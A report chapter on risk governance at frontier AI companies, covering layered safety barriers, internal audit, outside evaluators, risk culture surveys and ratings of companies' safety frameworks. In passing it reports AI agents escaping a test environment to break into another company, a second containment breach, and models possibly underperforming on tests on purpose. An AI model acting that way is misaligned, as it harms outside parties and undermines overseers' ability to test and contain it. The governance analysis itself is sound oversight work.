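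The research mostly covered organisations with good safety records, so it can't show how many organisations with the same habits had disasters anyway. Normal accident theory, a rival view, holds that complex technology will sometimes fail however well people manage it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that neither theory entirely fitted the accident.

Chip designers and developers of self-driving cars may offer a closer comparison, because they also build new things whose faults can be ruinous. Chip companies often employ more engineers to check a design than to produce it. A self-driving car developer may start a car in one district in good weather before letting it drive elsewhere. An AI company could likewise give a new model a few tools in a closed environment and add others only after testing each one.

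Discarding all five habits for this reason would probably be a mistake, because suspicion of familiar labels matters more when the hazard keeps changing.

Attention to operations is probably the habit that transfers least well, because staff can spot something abnormal only if they know what a new model normally does.

### Rules that staff will follow

Staff tend to ignore rules that they think exist to protect the organisation from blame. Suppose a laboratory makes biologists wash their hands for 15 minutes after any spill, even of a liquid they know is harmless. They conclude that the rule is there to protect the laboratory legally, and may then be just as impatient with a warning light on a protective suit. Training doesn't fully prevent such carelessness, since people who understand a danger also relax after working beside it for months without an accident.

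A company can separate the few rules that prevent serious harm from the many that serve other purposes, and write down what harm each of those few prevents. If it has 60 rules for running agents and only 12 are essential, engineers should know which 12. Anyone should be able to challenge a rule, and the risk team should drop it if nobody can explain its purpose. An engineer who has seen the company drop a pointless rule has more reason to trust the remaining ones.

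The other difficulty is that a second priority tends to get dropped. If executives tell staff to ship quickly and to be careful, a team can use either instruction as an excuse for failing at the other. A small group of executives can perhaps keep several priorities in mind, but an engineer working late at night needs to know which one comes first. If following one of the 12 essential rules would delay a launch, the company should always accept the delay.

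Executives also need to plan for the researchers whose work they pause. Researchers with nothing to do may worry about their jobs, press for an early restart or leave for a less careful competitor. The company can prepare other work for them, such as repairing monitoring software, and promise that nobody will lose pay or their job because of a pause.

### Trial and error or layers of precaution

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, resigned after three and a half years at the company. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises the essay he published in The Atlantic on 3 October. Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI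 Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow as systems become more capable.

Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that this means layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. He concedes that AI companies don't know how to do this, but adds that "other people do".

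One of his examples is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. It supports his argument well because errors in a test environment are supposed to be harmless, but this one harmed another company, which had never agreed to take part in the test. In September another OpenAI agent got past the company's containment by a different route, so repairing the fault behind the first failure evidently did not prevent the second.

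OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. OpenAI had paused training twice in two months and had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is evidence for the first part of its reply. But the reply doesn't answer Robinson's main point that a company should have such precautions before a failure shows it needs them.

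The case for gradual deployment is stronger than OpenAI's short statement suggests. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations. Testers who hold 2,000 conversations have only an 18% chance of seeing it. If the company then releases the model to a small group who hold 50,000 conversations, the chance of at least one case is over 99%. Real users also ask things that testers would never think of. A company that releases nothing for two years gets none of this evidence, and its next model may then differ much more from the last one it released.

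The nuclear comparison has limits too. Nuclear engineers know fairly well what their barriers have to withstand, whereas nobody can list everything the next AI model might do. The nuclear industry also learned some of its caution from its mistakes. American operators, for example, began inspecting each other's plants only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Gradual deployment works if the first failure is small, somebody notices it and the company can undo it. Medical advice to a limited group of users can meet these conditions if the company watches for bad answers and corrects them quickly. An agent that may break into other companies' computers does not meet them, and neither does a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Robinson is right that precautions have to come first for those risks. With precautions in place, a company can still learn by trial and error,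 for example by letting agents attack a disconnected copy of its own network.

Multiple barriers help most when they fail independently. If each of three barriers fails one time in 100, all three will fail together only one time in a million. But if a single mistake, such as a wrong network setting, disables all three barriers one time in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000. Different people should therefore build the barriers, using different software where possible.

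Layered barriers are also vulnerable to normalisation of deviance, because when one of the three breaks, the other two usually hold and work continues as before. If nobody repairs the broken barrier, the chance of a complete failure rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, but staff see no difference from month to month. The company should test each barrier separately and stop the work that depends on a barrier whenever it is down, even if the other two are holding.

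## Checking the risk function through internal audit and outside testing

A company that plans to test each of its safety barriers separately also needs someone to check that the tests take place. The engineers in charge of a barrier may say that they test it every month, and the risk function may take their word for it. Internal auditors look up the test records. They ask whether the reviews happened, whether the evidence behind them was sound, and whether the board heard the truth about the results, but they don't decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

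A board can be misinformed even when nobody lies to it. For example, a research team may mistakenly believe that its monitoring covers every agent, and the risk function may repeat this to the directors without checking.

### The case for internal audit

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) argues that directors, who are legally responsible for overseeing risk, need a source of information besides the executives. The chief risk officer tells them how high the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that report, since its method may be flawed, for example.

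Tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead a board. The company may never have run a test that other developers consider essential. The people who built the model may explain away a worrying result. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test. Schuett suggests that auditors question how the company chose its tests, ask other developers what they run, and sit in when staff discuss the results. This ordinary audit work would deal with the first two problems fairly well. The other two are open research questions that a small audit team is unlikely to settle. If the auditors started running their own experiments on deception, as Schuett thinks some could, someone else would have to check those experiments.

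Auditors could also check whether a company keeps the promises in its safety framework. Pausing a model is so expensive that everyone working on it has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. For example, when OpenAI let some work on Astra continue in August 2026, an internal auditor could have told the board whether the company was keeping its promise about Critical models.

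Schuett's third proposal is to let employees take their concerns to internal audit. This would help with a weakness of reporting to the risk function, which has some influence over people's careers. Auditors answer to the board, and since they work for the company, an employee can show them confidential material without leaking it.

In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 86% of 51 experts agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) should have an internal audit team. This is weak evidence that such teams work, because it is easy to agree with a statement in a survey. Schuett also cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher profits. These are somewhat better evidence, but well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors,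 and preventing fraud is very different from preventing a catastrophe.

Schuett concedes that internal audit would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Repeating the assessments could have taken further weeks or months. But he argues that haste can be expensive too, as when Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The risk of such a loss gives a company a financial reason to check for embarrassing errors, which investors notice at once, but little reason to audit its precautions against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

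Internal audit can lose its independence too, because senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who formally answer to the board. This is one reason Schuett wants outside auditors as well. Audits are also difficult because few people know both AI and auditing, and no established method for auditing the risks of frontier AI existed when Schuett wrote. He recommends hiring both AI experts and auditors and having them train one another.

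### Which companies say they have it

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which rated companies' published frameworks in December 2025, found that Microsoft's framework named an internal audit function. Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored zero on this point. xAI got 10% for promising to review regularly whether it was following its framework. A company with a low score may still have auditors but not mention them in its framework. Internal auditors traditionally examine finances, so a company that has them should state whether they also examine AI risk.

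The framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 still doesn't mention an internal audit function. It provides for legal and compliance reviews to make sure that risk management follows the framework, and for an assessment at least once a year of whether the framework is still adequate. These reviews are useful, but lawyers and compliance staff are part of management. OpenAI also has outside audits and certification for computer security, but these don't cover whether its decisions to release models were sound.

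Anthropic says it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and shares it with its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and independent reviewers. It also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard requires a company to audit its own AI management periodically, but the auditors can be employees from another department who report to managers. Schuett uses "internal auditors" to mean auditors who report to the board, so the certificate doesn't show whether Anthropic has them.

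### Setting up an audit team

Schuett left open how a company should organise internal audit day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) fills in much of this, drawing mainly on professional auditing standards.

The head of internal audit reports to the board and proposes a plan of audits for the coming year, which the board or one of its committees approves. To make it harder for executives to capture internal audit, the board should protect this person's job and pay as it does the chief risk officer's, and require its approval for any change to the plan. Otherwise an executive who wants to avoid a particular audit can have it postponed until the auditors run out of time.

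Auditors have to plan how to divide their time among models, the systems around them, and the decisions people make about them. Gomez and colleagues compare these three areas as follows.

| What the auditors examine | Typical question | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests and filters work as the company says? | Gets closest to the danger itself | Needs scarce experts, may delay a release and goes out of date quickly |
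| The systems around it | Would monitoring catch misuse, and could staff stop it? | Experienced computer auditors can do much of the work | Doesn't show how dangerous the model is |
| Decisions | Did the right people decide, with the right information? | Cheapest, and stays valid longest | Good procedures can hide safeguards that don't work |

An audit of documents alone would have found little wrong at the credit agency Equifax before its 2017 breach. The company had lists of risks and policies for handling incidents, but attackers got in through a flaw that it knew about and had not repaired.

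A small audit team should probably start with systems and decisions, because in most companies nobody independent checks them. The risk function and outside evaluators already test models.

Auditors on the company's own staff know how it works and can keep its secrets inside the company. But outsiders may doubt their independence, and a former safety researcher could be asked to audit a filter she helped design. A waiting period before she audits her old team would prevent that. An outside firm can start sooner and has done hundreds of audits, but the company has to give it sensitive information, and the firm may also hope to sell the company advice. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs. A company can change its mix of staff and outside auditors as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, contracted out all its internal audit in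 2018 but did most of it with its own staff by 2024.

Organisation charts and written procedures show auditors only how a safeguard is supposed to work. To find out whether people follow the procedures, auditors need interviews, incident records and system logs. They seldom need a copy of the model itself, which is the most dangerous thing to lose. When they do need to examine something that sensitive, they can work in a closed computing environment from which nobody can copy files. If the company refuses access, the auditors should tell the board in their report that they can give only limited assurance, and explain why.

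Internal auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year. Frontier companies have released a major model roughly every 110 days, so a year-old audit of a filter may describe a product that is three major releases old. Auditing everything every quarter would exhaust the auditors and the engineers who answer their questions. Gomez and colleagues recommend yearly audits for things that change slowly, automated checks for things like access logs, and rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or a sudden change. The audit plan itself is easy to update, and they think a frontier company should revisit it during the year, for instance every quarter.

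Rules can also change more often than audits take place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions that took effect between 24 February and 8 July. Anyone auditing a decision from those months first has to establish which version applied when it was made.

The work takes more people than a company might expect. In Gomez and colleagues' sample plan, auditing the cyber capability tests takes 100 working days, auditing the filters takes 100, and auditing incident response takes 80. If an auditor has 220 working days a year, these three audits would take up nearly two-thirds of a two-person team's time.

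For each audit, the board should receive the findings in order of severity, management's response, and a deadline and named person for each repair. It should also receive a list of overdue repairs and requests for access that the company refused. Two of the checks that Gomez and colleagues suggest would be particularly useful to directors. In the first, auditors look for a decision that the safety framework stopped or changed. If they can't find any in two years, the framework may be having no effect. In the second, they look for releases that went ahead while a recorded concern was still unresolved.

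### An example: who can use the model for biology

The hypothetical company with the biology filter released its model on condition that only verified laboratories could use it for biology. The larger trial then showed that the model helped novices, so the company kept the restriction. Six months after the release, the company's two internal auditors examine whether the restriction works, because the safety case depends on it and nobody has tested it since the launch.

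They begin by collecting evidence:

- the written rule, under which staff must confirm a laboratory's identity and biosafety licence, and repeat the check every three months
- the list of 240 approved laboratories, each with one account, and the file on each
- the log of every account that used the model for biology in the past month, which the auditors extract themselves
- interviews with the employee who approves laboratories and the engineers who switch access on and off
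- the monthly reports on the restriction that went to the board's risk committee

Checking a file properly takes two hours, so checking all 240 would take one person 60 working days. The auditors instead pick 60 files at random. If one file in 20 were faulty, the sample would include at least one faulty file about 97% of the time. But if only one file were faulty, the auditors would have a 25% chance of picking it.

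Fifty-seven files are in order and three contain no biosafety licence. The auditors look for a cause before estimating the total number of faulty files, which scaling up from the sample would put at about 12. All three were approved in the same week, when the employee who normally does the checks was on holiday and a salesman stood in for him. The auditors read every file from that week and find eight without a licence, including the original three.

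The auditors also check the log against the approved list, because a sample drawn from the list can't reveal an account that has access without being on it. The log contains 252 accounts, 12 more than the list. The 12 belong to laboratories whose approval has expired. Engineers were supposed to remove their access by hand and had fallen behind, in one case by 11 weeks.

The auditors tell the head of product and the chief risk officer the same afternoon, because a danger that still exists has to be dealt with before the final report is ready. The company suspends all 20 accounts.

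The auditors then turn to the risk function. Every month the chief risk officer told the board's committee that only verified laboratories had access. His staff had copied this claim from a summary by the product team, which had counted the names on the approved list. Nobody in the risk function had looked at the log. The auditors put this in their report as well, although the chief risk officer argues that the product team made the mistake.

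| Part of the report | What the auditors write |
|---|---|
| Finding | 20 laboratories could use the model for biology without a valid check |
| Causes | The reviewer had no trained stand-in, and engineers removed expired access by hand |
| Effect | The safety case did not hold, and at least two monthly reports to the board were wrong |
| Severity | High |
| What has to change | Access must end when approval does; sales staff must not approve laboratories; the risk function must check the log every month |
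| Who must do it | The head of product, within 30 days; the chief risk officer for the monthly check |

The auditors state in their report what the repair must achieve but leave the design to the engineers, because auditors who designed it would later be judging their own work.

After 30 days the head of product reports that access now ends automatically. The risk function's mistake was to accept such a claim without testing it, so the auditors create a test account and let its approval expire. The account can no longer use the model through the company's website, but it still can through the interface for programmers. The finding stays open, and the board's committee hears that the repair is overdue.

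### Internal auditors and outside evaluators

A company can also invite outsiders to test its models and safeguards. They have different strengths from internal auditors.

| | Internal auditors | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | They answer to the board, but the company employs them | The company doesn't employ them, but they may need its fees or its permission to return |
| Access | They can go back for more records all year | They see what the company agrees to show them, often for a few days or weeks |
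| Expertise | They know the company's systems and how to follow a paper trail | They know how to test models, and may have tested those of several companies |
| Freedom to publish | They report to the board in private | They can often publish, within limits agreed with the company |

Outsiders' access varies widely. Gomez and colleagues describe a review in which METR assessed OpenAI's method for testing whether a model could become dangerous with further training. METR didn't have the model, so it could judge only the method and not the result. For a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, METR relied mainly on written answers, interviews and a checklist, and rated where the evidence was strong or limited. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models, but only for a fixed period and with a cap on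 how much it could request.

Giving outside testers more access can reveal problems that the company's own staff have missed. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports gaps in OpenAI's monitoring that the two outsiders found during three weeks of deep access. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the wider coverage that the company has since introduced.

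Someone has to check, however, that the fixes still work six months after the outside evaluators leave, and internal auditors are well placed to do this. They also know which teams are always late with their records, so they can tell outside evaluators where to look. A critical report from an outside evaluator, in turn, makes it harder for executives to dismiss the same criticism from their own auditors.

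The independence of outside evaluators depends a good deal on who hires them. If the head of product picks them, she can choose those who were easy on the last model. The board's risk committee should choose them instead, and pay them the same whatever they find. Anthropic says its outside reviewers should be "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested", at least after its models become able to greatly speed up AI research. Disinterest may be the hardest of these qualities to find, because the field is small and many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them or hope to.

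A contract with an evaluator should set the terms of publication before the work starts. It should let the company remove details that would help an attacker or a rival, but not the conclusion or a statement of what the evaluators asked to see and didn't get. If the two sides disagree about whether something is a secret, an independent director can decide.

Several sets of checkers can also confuse the people they report to. A board that receives separate reports on the model, security and compliance, each with its own severity scale, may miss a danger that falls between them. Schuett recommends that all the checkers use the same terms and thresholds, share information, and submit joint reports where possible. The head of internal audit can combine the findings, but the directors should still get the original reports. A joint summary could easily omit a disagreement between two evaluators,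 which may be the most important thing in those reports.

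## Judging whether a company's risk culture is real

Internal auditors can tell whether staff followed a procedure. Directors, investors and prospective employees also want to know what staff do when no procedure applies or nobody is checking, which depends on risk culture. Any evaluation of risk culture is partly subjective, as *Risk governance, structures, culture, and behavior* points out, because rules work only as well as people apply them. An assessor therefore needs several kinds of evidence and has to know how each can mislead.

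### What surveys of bank staff show

The obvious method is to ask employees, and researchers have tried this at banks. Sheedy and Griffin (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, analysed 10,730 responses from 113 business units of three large banks. Their 22 questions on culture covered whether the bank values risk management, whether staff deal with problems early, whether people ignore or excuse breaches, and whether the immediate manager sets a good example.

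Employees who thought people around them ignored or excused breaches were more likely to admit bending rules themselves and to say that colleagues manipulated controls. Personal characteristics, risk structures (such as training, policies and pay) and culture together accounted for 42% of the variation in the bad conduct employees admitted. Culture added 13 percentage points to what the other two explained.

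These figures probably overstate how well culture scores predict conduct, because each person reported both in the same questionnaire. Someone who dislikes her employer may answer every question negatively. Sheedy and Griffin also didn't compare the scores with the banks' losses. They cite research on industrial safety in which similar surveys predicted how frequent and severe accidents were. That is encouraging, but BP's experience suggests that a measure that works for common accidents may not reveal the danger of an explosion. The index that Ellul and Yerramilli linked to lower tail risk at banks measures rank, pay and board oversight, so it doesn't show whether culture scores predict rare, large losses.

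In late 2021, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, invited about 165,500 employees of 18 banks to take a risk culture survey. According to APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture*, the areas with low scores were often those where its supervisors had already found weaknesses. This is better evidence than a correlation between answers to the same questionnaire, although APRA gives no figure for how closely the scores matched the supervisors' findings. APRA also warns that a survey alone is not enough to judge a bank's culture.

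The survey also found that executives and other staff saw the same bank differently. Three-quarters of executives believed that their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management, while legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive. Executives were also 8 percentage points more positive than employees who manage nobody about whether people felt safe to speak up. Yet all ranks gave similar answers about whether the bank encouraged them to report risks promptly. Junior staff evidently knew that the bank wanted them to report risks but were less sure that it was safe to do so. Sheedy and Griffin also found that senior people rated culture more highly, and they think the most likely reason is that others hide bad news from them.

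Differences between teams can be larger still. In the three banks, the proportion of favourable scores on ignoring or excusing breaches ranged from 28% in one unit to 90% in another. Members of the same unit mostly agreed with each other, so the differences weren't just individual complaints. *Success of cultural change rests with local managers* reports that a larger study by the same university, covering 22,145 employees of six banks, also found significant differences between units of the same bank.

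An average for a whole AI company could hide the most important result. Suppose that in nine of ten equally large teams, 80% of staff say their concerns get a proper answer, but in the tenth only 20% do. The company's average is a respectable 74%, but that offers little reassurance if the tenth team runs agents with access to internal systems.

### Evidence from inside the company

An assessor whom the company lets in can check the survey against other evidence.

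| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, by rank and team | Where executives and staff disagree, and which teams avoid bad news | People give the answer they think the company wants |
| Interviews | How people reached a particular decision | Executives pick or coach the interviewees |
| Decisions that risk advice changed | Whether risk staff have influence | Staff record trivial edits as changes |
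| Time taken to resolve concerns | Whether reports lead to action | Averages leave out cases that are still open |
| Turnover and promotion of risk staff | Whether careful work harms a career | The numbers are small, and people leave for many reasons |
| Missed tests | Whether deadlines override rules | The company shortens the list of required tests |

Survey questions about events are more useful than questions about feelings. "When you last raised a concern, did you get an answer within two weeks?" is better than "Do you feel safe speaking up?" because the assessor can compare the answers with the log of concerns. Surveys work badly for very small groups. In a risk team of eight, one person's answer changes the result by 12.5 percentage points, and colleagues can easily guess who said what. The assessor should interview all eight instead.

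The assessor should choose some interviewees from a full staff list, and also interview former employees and people who lost an argument about a release. It helps to ask each person separately about the same decision before looking at the record. If the head of product says that a tester objected only in the last week before release, and the tester says she objected two months earlier, dated messages can show who is right.

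The average time a company takes to resolve concerns can mislead if it leaves out open cases. Suppose staff raised 40 concerns. The company closed 36 of them after five days each, and the other four have been open for 200 days. It can truthfully report an average of five days for closed cases. If the assessor includes the open cases at their current age, the average is 24.5 days and rising.

Turnover in a small risk team is weak evidence about risk culture by itself. If engineers at a company have a 15% chance of leaving in any year, a risk team of eight with the same rate has about a one in three chance of losing at least two people that year, even if nothing is wrong. Following individuals is more useful. The assessor can list everyone who objected in writing to a release in the past three years and compare their later promotions with those of colleagues at the same level. The numbers will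 still be small, but a dismissal soon after an objection deserves a close look even if objectors are promoted as often as their colleagues on average.

A company that runs every required test may have reduced the number it requires. If it required 50 tests for last year's model and only 35 for this year's, the assessor should ask who removed the other 15 and why.

### When the risk team never blocks anything

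A risk team that has never blocked a release may be powerless, or it may have resolved every problem before the final review. The lack of blocked releases is little evidence for either explanation over the other.

Suppose an influential team resolves most problems early, so that only 2% of releases reach the final review with a flaw serious enough to block them. The team would still have about a 67% chance of blocking none of 20 releases, compared with 100% for a powerless team. An assessor who initially thought the two equally likely, and then saw no blocks in 20 releases, should be only 60% confident that the team is powerless.

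Earlier records are far more informative because they can show what an influential team changed, such as a safeguard that engineers added after a worrying test, a narrower launch or a later date. Suppose an influential team makes a substantial change to 30% of releases and a powerless one to 5%. Finding no such change in 20 releases would then be about 450 times as likely with the powerless team as with the influential one. The real percentages are uncertain, and staff may agree on changes in conversation without recording them. But even with less extreme numbers, an assessor learns more from drafts than from a count of refusals.

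Frequent refusals aren't necessarily a good sign either. They may mean that product teams ignore the risk staff until the last week.

### Evidence from outside

People without access have to rely on what companies publish and what others reveal about them.

The reports that companies publish with new models show which tests they ran and sometimes when. They can also make an open company look worse than a secretive one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI was the only one of nine companies to disclose how outside testing related to use by its own staff. The disclosure reflected badly on OpenAI because the outside tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. Other companies may have done the same or worse, and an assessor should count their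 failure to disclose against them.

Departures can suggest that something is wrong, especially if several people leave within a few months of each other and independently give the same reason. But journalists report on people who leave, and rarely on those who stay because conditions have improved. A former employee's claim that the company skipped a specific test is more useful than several general complaints about the culture, because others can check it.

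An assessor can learn the most from whether a company keeps its promises when doing so becomes difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its tests, although it had committed to sharing the results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyber capabilities in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. An outsider can't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but the timing is a good reason to ask whether it did.

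A company may also have a sound reason for changing a promise. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it published a long explanation. The new promise is weaker, but the explanation lets outsiders judge the reasoning. Google DeepMind gave no clear justification when it replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

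Regulatory filings are usually more reliable than blog posts, because a false statement in a filing can bring penalties. Lawyers word filings cautiously for the same reason, so a filing may be accurate and still reveal little. Comparing a company's documents can help. For example, OpenAI's framework for regulators sets a far lower threshold for severe harm than its Preparedness Framework. An assessor could ask which threshold staff use when they decide on a release.

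### SaferAI's ratings of 12 safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has made the most detailed comparison of published frameworks. In December 2025 it rated 12 companies on 65 criteria, which it adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

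Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company scores 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it gives decent information but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A company that writes "we may" scores lower than one that writes "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

The table also includes earlier governance scores for five of the companies, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025 using the same criteria.

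| Company | Overall | Governance | Governance, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 48% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | – |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | – |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | – |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 23% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | – |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | – |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | – |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | – |

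The median framework score is 18% overall and 20% for governance. A company that copied the best provision in any of the 12 frameworks for every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance. Companies could therefore improve their governance substantially on paper by using provisions that already exist. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, has the second-highest governance score, but SaferAI helped write its framework.

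Anthropic's governance score shows how the weights work.

| Component | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 44% | 11.0 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 39% | 7.8 |
| Audit | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Oversight by the board and other bodies | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 63% | 6.3 |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 3.6 |
| Total | 100% | | 48.7 |

The total rounds to 49% and applies to Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten. Culture makes up a tenth of the governance score and so only 2.5% of the overall rating.

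A weighted average can also hide a serious gap. Having an executive risk officer is one of six equally weighted criteria under advice and challenge, and Anthropic scored 75% on it for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Without that officer, its governance score would fall only to 46%. Good provisions elsewhere would almost offset, in the score, the loss of the one executive whose job is to enforce the policy, so an assessor should read the individual criteria before the total.

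SaferAI rates what companies commit to in their frameworks and acknowledges that practice may be better or worse. It gave xAI 58% for culture, second only to Anthropic. In its framework, xAI wrote that it takes safety seriously, promised to protect whistleblowers and said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. About six months later, the Future of Life Institute reported no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

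SaferAI's ratings can also understate what a company does. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind zero for encouraging staff to speak up because the company's framework doesn't cover the subject. But the Future of Life Institute counted Google DeepMind among the companies that had shared details of a whistleblowing policy or published something related, such as an anonymous hotline. SaferAI also doesn't judge whether a promised process is any good, so a company could score well for a clear threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

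### Changes in the Future of Life Institute's index

The five companies' governance scores improved little between July and December 2025. All five scored zero both times for having a central risk function. On internal audit, Google DeepMind and xAI each gained 10 points, and the other three didn't change. On culture, Anthropic and Meta didn't change, and the other three gained between five and eight points.

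Most of these changes are small enough that they could reflect a scorer's judgement. xAI had one of the larger changes. Its score for using outside auditors fell from 50% to 10% because the August version of its framework dropped an earlier commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

The newest edition of the index came out in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six subjects using 37 indicators, and each expert decided how much each indicator should count. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. These are the governance and accountability grades for the five companies above, alongside their grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December.

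| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

A change of one grade may mean very little. OpenAI's overall grade also fell from C+ to C, but its average only dropped from 2.31 to 2.28 on a scale that runs to 4.3. A new expert had joined the panel, which could easily explain a drop that small.

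The index combines risk ownership, oversight and culture in a single indicator, so its 2026 grades don't show whether any company now has a central risk function. The reviewers found no internal or external audit mechanism at Google DeepMind and advised Meta to set one up. They credited Anthropic with a commitment to outside audits, but found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. The institute says it may undervalue safety culture because it relies on practices that companies can document.

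The index has one advantage over SaferAI's ratings, because its reviewers also look at conduct. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. However, they used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade leaves out the break-in at Hugging Face, the pauses in training, the decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra and the dismissal of the three researchers. Together, these events reveal more about OpenAI's culture than its framework does.

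### Questions that are hard to answer falsely

An assessor with limited time should ask for dated records, choose the cases and, where possible, watch something happen.

1. Which release did risk advice change most in the past year? Ask for the plan from before the advice and the plan from after it.
2. When did an executive last overrule the risk function, and what did the board receive? Compare the board's papers with the reviewer's original objection.
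3. What happened to these ten concerns? Pick them from the full log, include some that are still open, and ask the people who raised them whether they agree with the answer.
4. Where do the people who objected to a release now work? Get the names from the release records, because the company may forget the ones who left.
5. Which tests were unfinished when staff or customers first used the latest model? Check the test logs against the list of required tests for the previous model.
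6. Which safety promise has cost the company most to keep? Ask for the date of the promise, the date of the decision and an estimate of the lost revenue or computing time.
7. Can the chief risk officer pause a small training run this afternoon? Choose the run, and time how long it takes to stop.

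## What law and industry bodies add to internal effort

A company that gives its chief risk officer the power to pause a training run can later take that power away. Law can make that harder, and so can an industry body whose members inspect each other. Some critics argue that internal arrangements are worth little without such outside pressure.

### Whether strong risk functions need a regulator

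Critics point out that well-developed risk management mostly appears in industries such as banking, nuclear power and medical research, where regulators demand it. Companies in these industries hire risk staff partly to avoid fines and public embarrassment. On this view, a company that faces neither threat will hire fewer risk staff and listen to them less.

A related argument is that an unusual corporate structure will last only until it costs the company's backers money. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, which mostly come from investors and suppliers of computing power who expect a return. If a company's board or safety framework blocks a profitable model, these backers can support a less careful rival instead. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees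 threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. However, the board never gave a clear safety reason for the dismissal, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a board objected to a dangerous model.

Banking only partly supports the first argument. The American bank holding companies that Ellul and Yerramilli studied faced broadly similar rules, but some had much stronger risk functions than others, and the companies with stronger ones had lower tail risk in the crisis. Rules alone can't explain that difference. After the crisis, US regulators required large banks to have a chief risk officer, but Silicon Valley Bank went without one for about eight months in 2022. When it collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors.

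American nuclear power operators set up their own inspection body without a law requiring it, but they did so after an accident and while the government was tightening its rules. The best example of a company acting without government pressure comes from software security. In 2002 Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months so that some 8,500 engineers could learn about security and search the code for flaws. No regulator had ordered this, but damaging worms had spread through Microsoft's products the year before, and customers were angry. The effect of that pressure evidently didn't last, because two decades later a government board found the company's security culture inadequate. Customers also press hardest about harms they suffer themselves, so they may not press as hard about a catastrophe that would mostly hurt strangers.

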